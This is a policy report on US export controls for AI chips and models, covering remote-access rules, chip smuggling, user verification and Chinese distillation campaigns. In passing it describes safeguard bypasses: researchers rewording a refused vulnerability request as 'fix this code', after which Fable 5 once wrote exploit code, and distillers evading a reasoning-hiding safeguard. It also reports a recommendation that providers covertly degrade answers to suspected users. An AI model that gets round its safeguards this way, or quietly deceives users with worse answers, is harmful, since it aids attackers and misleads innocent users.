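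The need to protect intelligence is a good reason to keep evidence secret, but it rarely requires hiding the whole decision. SK Telecom would have learned of the decision anyway when it lost access to Mythos. Officials could often tell a company whether their concern was an investor, a supplier or a partner without revealing how they knew, although even that might reveal too much if they suspected a single employee. They could also be required to show another department "specific and articulable facts" in private, as they are for an Entity List entry. As things stand, SK Telecom could sell its investment in UNISK and still not know whether that had removed the objection.

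## Controls on renting advanced chips abroad

In November 2026, five months after its confidential order to Anthropic, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule on rented computing that applies to anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a foreign data center. It sets how much computing the data center can provide to Chinese companies before a license is required.

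BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the President, had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

### Renting what they could not buy

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

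The requirement covered chips supplied to a Chinese company, but not chips that a Malaysian company bought and rented to a Chinese one. BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, so data centers could give remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a license, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

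BIS has narrowed this gap by requiring a license to export, reexport or transfer the chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing to the companies described above. It has not declared that a rental is an export. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a data center in Kuala Lumpur imports chips to serve Malaysian banks and later wants to rent them to a company in Shenzhen. That change of end use counts as a transfer, so the data center needs a license first. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export.

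The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

The rule does not appear to cover a data center in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company, because nothing leaves the United States or changes use in a foreign country.

### How much computing is "significant"

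The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and about 750 of them would reach the threshold. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased restrictions on selling H200-class chips to China in January, covers chips with a TPP of up to 21,000. About 570 chips with that TPP would reach the threshold.

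Leading AI developers train their models on many thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to affect any Chinese company trying to compete with them. A university department or small startup would rarely reach it.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several of its own sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads. But a Chinese company might still be able to rent 500 chips from each of several unrelated operators whose facilities are not linked, and each operator would know only about its own contract.

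Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, because a customer could use the same chips to train a language model. The operator would need some way to know what its customer is running.

### Identifying the customer

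Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a data center operator cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

BIS also requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This check is broader than the headquarters test that decides whether a license is necessary. A startup based in Singapore with a large Chinese investor but no Chinese parent would pass the headquarters test, but the data center operator would still have to investigate the investor.

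Operators may also have to investigate their customers' customers, because the rule covers indirect access. If a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 chips and resells the computing power to a laboratory in Beijing, the rule covers the laboratory's use. The reseller has a commercial reason not to identify its clients to the operator, because the operator might then approach them directly.

### When the rule took effect

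BIS released the text of the rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register. It is an "interim final" rule, so BIS could put it into force before asking for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing to the restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to existing data center services, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as a grace period for pending and ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

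Morrison Foerster also says that, in the rule, BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals. Operators could cite the agency's own opinions that such rentals were not exports. That may be why BIS threatens to restrict their future supplies.

### The five countries

A second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

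Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the country-based license requirement if the supplier files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. A Malaysian company that wants 50 chips for medical research needs a license, while an American cloud company building a large data center nearby does not. The American company would still need a license under the data center rule if it rented enough of those chips to a Chinese customer.

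BIS also tightened its checks on factories that make or package advanced chips. These factories must presume that certain chips are controlled data center chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS gave them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country subject to license requirements. Without the tighter checks, a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them.

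### Rented chips and finished models

The rule covers computing power and does not appear to restrict the use of a finished model. BIS says it wants to stop companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train or run advanced models. Sending prompts to a finished model does not let a customer train its own model on the provider's chips.

The words "direct or indirect access" could still cause disputes. If a provider set aside 800 chips in Singapore to run a model for one Chinese customer, BIS could argue that the provider was supplying computing to that customer. An ordinary account would fall far below the threshold.

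| | June 2026 order on models | November 2026 rule on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Confidential letter | Published regulation |
| Who must get a license | Anthropic | Anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips |
| Whose access it restricts | All foreign nationals | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Minimum amount of use | None | More than 12 million TPP |
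| What needs a license | Exports of two named models | Chips for certain data centers |
| Public comment | None | After the rule took effect |

The November rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order because chips are physical items that the EAR plainly cover. BIS could not easily use the same method for a model running on American servers, because no chip would go abroad.

### The Remote Access Security Act

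The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January by an overwhelming majority, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The act would let BIS control remote access directly, without having to find an export or transfer of a chip. BIS could then write a rule for American data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

The bill is not law, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. The November rule deals with the foreign data centers that had caused the most concern, which may have made the bill seem less urgent.

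### Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors have described its alleged role in a criminal case that began in March 2026 with charges against employees of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips.

On December 8, the Justice Department announced a new version of the indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Shao ordered servers through companies he owned to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The defendants allegedly sent the servers to China and used replicas to deceive US inspectors. The Justice Department also says that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese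 missile and radar systems.

If the allegations are true, checking the buyer's name would have revealed little. Super Micro's records would have shown an order from one of Shao's companies, and a more careful investigator might have traced it to a data center company in Singapore. Finding the Chinese customers would have required one more step, and the people who knew about them had reason to hide them. Even news reports differ in how they describe Megaspeed, which Johnson calls a Chinese company.

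Shao is a fugitive. The other two defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, an American citizen awaiting trial, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Taiwanese citizen who remains at large. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Neither the company nor any of the defendants appears to have responded publicly to the new indictment.

Alice Huang led Megaspeed until 2025. Some US policymakers suspect her of working for the Chinese government, and her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, contributed to his brief resignation in November. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Johnson cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the Huangs' ties enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The two figures may measure different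 things.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Both statements came five days before the new indictment.

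The indictment is about servers allegedly sent to China, which was illegal without a license long before November. It therefore supports the new license requirement for Singapore more than it supports the controls on renting. But a Chinese company could use the same kind of intermediaries to hide its identity and rent chips without smuggling anything.

### A blacklisted university's H200 chips

A smaller purchase suggests that the Entity List does not always keep advanced chips from blacklisted institutions in China. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has a history of defense research, bought two H200 chips in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Korea Herald. BIS normally denies licenses for H200 sales to blacklisted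 institutions such as this university.

Reuters found the purchase in a procurement record on the university's website. The chips were for its management school, and the seller was a Chinese company called Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Reuters also found five contracts from 2026 in which the university rented computing from Chinese companies on H200s and other powerful Nvidia chips.

Two chips would be of little use for training an advanced model, and the management school may have used them harmlessly. The purchase is more worrying because it suggests the listing did little to deter the buyer, which published the record. A listing can stop Nvidia from selling to the university directly, but a local reseller has less to fear from a US agency.

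BIS's January policy on H200 sales requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, including by blacklisted parties, according to the Federal Register notice. If the university rented chips imported under that policy, the screening failed, but if the chips entered China illegally, the requirement never applied to them. The November rule would probably not help in either case, because rental contracts of this kind could easily fall below 12 million TPP.

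### Costs, countries and enforcement

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that it would close "dangerous export control loopholes". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises concerns about compliance costs, the choice of countries and the government's capacity to enforce the rule.

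*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. By November 25, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip were falling and Asian data centers were looking for American customers (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). Prices can fall for many reasons, but the search for new customers suggests that some operators had been counting on Chinese ones.

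BIS's main justification for the controls is that rented computing could help a foreign military or intelligence service develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. The threshold, the recommender exemption and the case-by-case reviews should limit the burden on ordinary businesses. They will do little for the operator of a data center built mainly for a Chinese AI developer, because BIS wants to cut off such customers.

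The choice of countries is harder to assess. The Megaspeed allegations are a reason to worry about Singapore, but they do not explain why BIS included Brazil. Smugglers could move to a sixth country, although the Commerce Secretary could then add it to the list. To get foreign governments to help enforce the rules, BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Malaysia has already said that its data centers must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

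Enforcement may be the most serious problem. If prosecutors are right about the replica servers, US inspectors could not reliably tell whether the real ones were still in place. Rentals are harder to detect, because an inspector could find every server in place and still not know who was using them. Officials would need customer records, which the operator keeps and a reseller can falsify.

BIS can still pressure a large operator by threatening to cut off the new chips it needs to stay competitive. The threat is much less effective against a shell company set up to place a single order.

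## How model providers check who their users are

Anthropic turned Fable 5 off for everyone in June because it could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. An AI provider usually knows roughly where a customer is and who pays the bill, but it rarely knows a user's citizenship or a company's ultimate owner. It knows even less about people who use its model through another business.

### From a person to the model

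Suppose a programmer in Singapore asks Claude to fix a bug. She is a Chinese citizen who works for a local shipping company with no Chinese owners. Anthropic's own rules allow this, since they depend on where she is and who owns her employer. Under the June 12 order, Anthropic would have needed a license to let her use Fable 5.

When a person opens their own account, Anthropic can see their payment details and the location of their internet connection, neither of which shows citizenship. It sometimes verifies identity as well. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, individuals present a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations give their legal name and other identifying details. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the checks. Anthropic introduced them in April 2026 for "a few use cases", as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport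 as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can also require a check when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

If she uses her employer's internal coding tool instead, the tool sends her question through the company's account. Anthropic knows who the company is but may not be able to tell her requests from a colleague's. The company probably has a copy of her work permit. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* therefore make the company partly responsible, by requiring both it and its users to follow the policy on supported countries, and Anthropic has to trust the company to do this.

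The company might also buy Claude through a cloud platform, such as Google's Vertex. Google then handles the billing and may know more about the customer than Anthropic does. Anthropic (2024) applied the same geographic limit to customers on Vertex and their users. But a customer can use several platforms at once, and each platform sees only its own share of the traffic. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI urged model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. Aggregators offer many developers' models through a single connection, and the agencies say some automatically hide information about the user.

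A reseller can hide the user completely. Anthropic found that one account that looked like a single customer was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to study orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A passport check on the account holder would not have identified the person writing the application.

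Users can reach an American model without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic believes one of these customers was probably affiliated with China's military, the People's Liberation Army. According to Anthropic, this customer was analyzing footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras to see whether one individual was behaving abnormally.

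Automated agents make it harder to say who the user is. Suppose the shipping company sets up an agent that looks for bugs every night. The Chinese programmer wrote the agent, a Canadian colleague filed the bug report it is working on, and an American manager will read the result. Anthropic sees only requests from the company's account at three in the morning. A nationality rule would have to specify which of these people counts as the user.

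Providers can also learn about users from what they write. Anthropic learned that one toxin researcher was part of a state-supported program because the researcher had told Claude. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Providers can only investigate this way if they keep their customers' conversations. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Fable 5, partly so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admits that this hurts its relations with customers.

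### What the June order meant for business customers

A company that had built Fable 5 into its software could have given foreign nationals access without realizing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies affected by the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to look beyond employees who logged in to Claude directly, because a sales platform or coding tool might call the model in the background. Some tools switch automatically to the newest model, so a company could start using a restricted one without choosing to.

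The firm suggested that companies:

- find every tool that could call the restricted models, including through an alias or as a fallback when another model is unavailable;
- work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use those tools;
- disable the connections or send the requests to another model;
- keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it;
- check whether any vendor was still sending requests to a restricted model on their behalf.

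This was a law firm's cautious reading, and nobody tested it. Anthropic had already turned the models off, so a forgotten connection would have produced an error message rather than an unlicensed export. The advice would matter more if a future order left a model running for Americans. A multinational would then have to sort its staff by nationality, and a mistake in one tool could put it in breach. Its liability would depend on whether using a model is an export, which is unsettled.

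### Why nationality is harder to check than location

A provider can block a country without asking its users anything. It checks the location of the internet connection and the payment details, and refuses service if they indicate a blocked country. This method makes mistakes, such as blocking an American tourist in Shanghai and admitting a Chinese citizen in Singapore, but it is quick and the provider can apply it to everyone.

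Anthropic's existing checks would not be enough to enforce a nationality rule, because the company accepts driver's licenses, which usually do not show citizenship. A passport does, but many Americans don't have one. A passport also does not show US permanent residency, and the June order did not apply to green card holders. To apply the order user by user, Anthropic would have had to accept proof of either US citizenship or a green card and treat everyone without it as foreign.

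A rule aimed only at Chinese citizens would be even harder to apply if it followed the deemed export rule, which goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese passport does not show whether its holder later became a permanent resident of Canada.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the check typically takes under five minutes. Difficult cases would cause most of the delay. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. If only 100 million of them went through the check, and one in a hundred needed ten minutes of a reviewer's time, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 80 people. The June order left no time for these reviews because it took effect immediately.

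A nationality rule would also reduce users' privacy. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) reports that Persona collects biometric templates of users' facial geometry. People can replace a stolen password but not their face. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. It currently asks only some users for ID, but a nationality rule would apply to everybody, including Americans, who would have to prove that they were exempt.

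Even then, the check would only establish who opened the account. A verified American could share a password or leave a laptop open, so the provider would still have to watch for unusual behavior.

### Approved organizations

Project Glasswing avoids most of these problems because Anthropic chooses the organizations that can use its Mythos models. Anthropic can investigate an organization before granting access, and the organization then decides which employees need the model. The government used a similar approach on June 26, when it exempted listed organizations and their foreign employees.

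Some evidence suggests that this works better than open access. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, whereas Chinese developers had repeatedly targeted models that anybody could sign up for. Anthropic could have missed attempts, and its statement does not cover other kinds of misuse, so it does not rule out the separate, unproven report that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

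In the same report, Anthropic argues more broadly for such lists. Its classifiers, built to stop novices from making known biological weapons, let through the work of the toxin researcher, who was designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Classifiers receive only the request, which does not reliably show what the person intends to do with the answer. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

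The main drawback is that Anthropic could not examine hundreds of millions of individuals the way it examined Glasswing's partners, who numbered about 200 after the June expansion. A small hospital or a lone security researcher may need the model as much as a large bank does but have nobody to vouch for them. Reddie is also uneasy about letting companies decide who can use strategically important technology, because their commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

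A list also depends on agreement about who belongs on it. Anthropic accepted SK Telecom, and the White House reportedly objected within days. Checking engineers' passports would not have prevented that dispute, because the alleged problem was the company's ties to China.

### Providers' rules on Chinese customers

Anthropic already barred customers in China when it added an ownership rule in September 2025. It said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that companies from barred regions were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule excludes any organization whose ownership puts it under control from a barred region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled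 by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule took effect immediately.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary may find it hard to resist that pressure. The companies could also use Claude's answers to train competing models.

Anthropic's ownership rule is broader than the government's suspended Affiliates Rule in that it applies even when the owner is not on a restricted list. If an ordinary Shanghai retailer owns 60 percent of a Singapore startup, Anthropic will not serve the startup, whereas the Affiliates Rule would apply only if the retailer were listed. The government's ownership threshold is slightly lower, however. A listed owner's 50 percent share is enough for BIS, while Anthropic's figure is "more than 50%". Anthropic might still refuse a company that is exactly half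 owned this way, since its wider test is control and majority ownership is only one example.

The announcement does not explain how to count indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a firm that owns 60 percent of another, multiplying the stakes gives it 36 percent of the second firm, but it can probably control both. Based on public information, SK Telecom would pass the ownership test because it has no known Chinese majority owner.

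Most other US providers have restricted access by location. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. The three US agencies say that Chinese developers got around regional restrictions to use models including Google's Gemini. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) and The Decoder describe Anthropic's ownership rule as a first for a US AI company, which implies that neither OpenAI nor Google had one in September 2025, though either could have added one since.

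| Provider | Limits by location | Ownership threshold, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not available in China and other unsupported regions | More than 50%, direct or indirect |
| OpenAI | Not available in China | None known |
| Google | Regional restrictions on Gemini | None known |

An ownership rule is hard to apply when a company hides its owner. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect the conversations as training data. The shell company does not disclose its parent and has no obvious links to it. The rule clearly covers such a company, but Anthropic had to discover the connection before it could apply it.

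### Chinese developers and Claude's answers

Distillation is common and often harmless. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that academics often distill commercial models in their research. The dispute is over developers that do it secretly, on a huge scale and against the provider's terms.

OpenAI has complained about distillation by Chinese companies for some time. According to Just Security (2026), Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that in a February 2026 memo, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation.

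Anthropic published much more detailed allegations that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic wrote to two senators on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's order. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

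The September report accuses seven developers. It gives totals for five of them, covering periods of different lengths, so the table below also shows a daily average for each.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | Not given |
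| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two are MiniMax and SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

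If Anthropic counted Alibaba's traffic the same way both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges took place after June 5. In that case, the campaign grew several times larger after Anthropic identified it. But Anthropic may have later linked some older traffic to Alibaba, which would make the growth look bigger than it was.

The totals overstate how much training data the developers collected. Moonshot allegedly used some exchanges to answer its own customers, and most of Zhipu's traffic went to cleaning up answers it already had. But Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought large improvements with fewer exchanges than these developers collected.

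### How Anthropic identified the developers

In February, Anthropic said it had connected the accounts to particular developers through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and shared technical infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and linked details from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

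These are good reasons for suspicion, and several would be hard to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic has published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it supports. Still, some of the details embarrass Anthropic as well, such as its admission that Moonshot and DeepSeek got past a safeguard meant to hide Claude's reasoning.

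The September advisory from the three US agencies supports much of the account. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, which Anthropic also accused, and adds StepFun. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying Beijing directed them. They do not disclose how much of their evidence came from the AI companies, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

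Some of its details are also questionable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. They also say that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says that only one of the cases in its September report involved Fable or Mythos models. In the one it describes, Zhipu targeted Fable, then gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. Moonshot also had little time, because Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and researchers were already discussing K3's technical innovations by July 23. Moonshot could have collected the data in those weeks, and the agencies may know something that Anthropic does not, but neither the agencies nor Anthropic has explained the discrepancy.

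Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* in July that researchers saw no evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled K3. Anthropic and the agencies did not publish their accounts until September. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

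Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's June letter, and none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote it as arguing that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and as threatening countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese developers. Anthropic and the agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but the ministry's reported remarks do not address the fraudulent accounts.

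### Limits of better checks

A House committee report from April, as described by ASIS International, found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries even after American developers tightened their controls. Stricter identity checks may therefore mainly burden honest customers, while determined developers find other suppliers. The checks could still make large campaigns slower and more expensive. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can ban all of the accounts together.

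More controversially, the three agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. The Next Web points out that providers would be doing this without proof, and that any users they wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The programmer in Singapore could respond to a failed identity check by sending another document, but if Claude quietly gave her bad code, she would probably think it had made a mistake.

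## Arguments for and against restricting who may use a model

Few people in this dispute think everyone should have access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself limits to selected organizations. The dispute is about what government restrictions on top of Anthropic's own would achieve, what harm they would do, and whether officials should impose them by private letter.

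### What China could get elsewhere

Restricting access to a model does little good if an adversary can get similar capabilities elsewhere. The security experts who petitioned the government in June wrote that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models" and that Beijing probably had better ones in private (Ortutay 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had put the gap at about six months, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

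A delay of a few months can still matter, because defenders who get a bug-finding model half a year before attackers can spend that time fixing their software. Project Glasswing is based on this idea. The delay matters most for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". The experts, however, wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at this. Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its product, but in June it also had a strong reason to play down the danger, so its claim deserves some weight. The delay matters less for Fable 5 if its safeguards work as Anthropic says and remove any unique offensive ability.

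Supporters of export controls have mostly argued about chips. The day before the order, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably decide the AI race and that China's best chips were falling further behind America's. This argument is harder to apply to models, because China has several developers that make good ones. A supporter could extend it by pointing out that Claude runs on advanced chips, so a Chinese company that uses Claude gets some of the benefit of hardware it cannot buy.

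Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) draw the opposite lesson from chip controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. They say that three years of tightening pushed China to build cheap, open models, and that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. They cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

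Feith compares chips while Graylin and Rosenwasser compare models, so both claims could be right. The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence of the models' ability, because cheap models attract a lot of traffic and the figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also does not show how good Chinese models would be by now if their developers had been free to buy any chip.

Users can also evade access rules. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation were already breaking its rules when they used fraudulent accounts. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that users can easily disguise their location, and that the June order did not stop an American from forwarding a model's answers to a foreigner. An access rule for a general-purpose model like Fable 5 would probably do more to inconvenience a Chinese laboratory than to deny it access. A short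 list of approved users for Mythos 5 is harder to evade.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thinks both supporters and opponents of restrictions are wrong. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the technologies where strict US controls encouraged buyers to look for alternatives or other countries to develop them. But he also expects that if American companies export freely, their products will reach China and Russia, directly or indirectly, and he thinks this matters more now that the United States has a capable rival. He recommends that the United States "run faster". That may be good long-term advice, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide within days whether to restrict a particular model.

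### What defenders lost

The experts objected mainly that the order hurt the people who protect computer systems. SC Media reported that they published their letter on June 14 and addressed it to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some early reports counted just over 80 signatories, and the Associated Press counted more than 100. They complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Defense One (2026) quotes them, and asked it to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks.

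Opponents of the controls argued that Amazon's bypass had only got Fable 5 to review code for security, which is defensive work. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added flaws of their own, and asked several Claude models to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused, and the researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". Anthropic privately showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity".

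This description makes the bypass sound more innocent than it was, because in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An attacker could also ask a model to fix somebody else's software to learn where its flaws are. The experts are more convincing when they argue that other models could do the same things, including Kimi, a Chinese model that Washington cannot switch off. Some officials seem to have later agreed. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of those involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

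The letter's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If Mythos-class models are not uniquely good, defenders could have switched to GPT-5.5 and lost little. If they are the best tools available, attackers would want them too. The signatories could reply that defenders use the model openly all day, while attackers get only what the safeguards fail to block. But that reply assumes the safeguards work, which officials doubted.

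The government gave no detailed public answer. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Ortutay's request for comment. CEPA reports that the White House called the order "a last resort" after "a highly credible trusted partner" had raised concerns. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns affecting the United States and its allies. The charge of "recklessness" reported by Fox Business was about the company's behavior, not how dangerous the model was. The closest thing to a technical reply was an official's earlier remark that other models were less capable than Mythos.

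The partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26 was consistent with the experts' view that defenders needed the tool, but it did not help defenders abroad.

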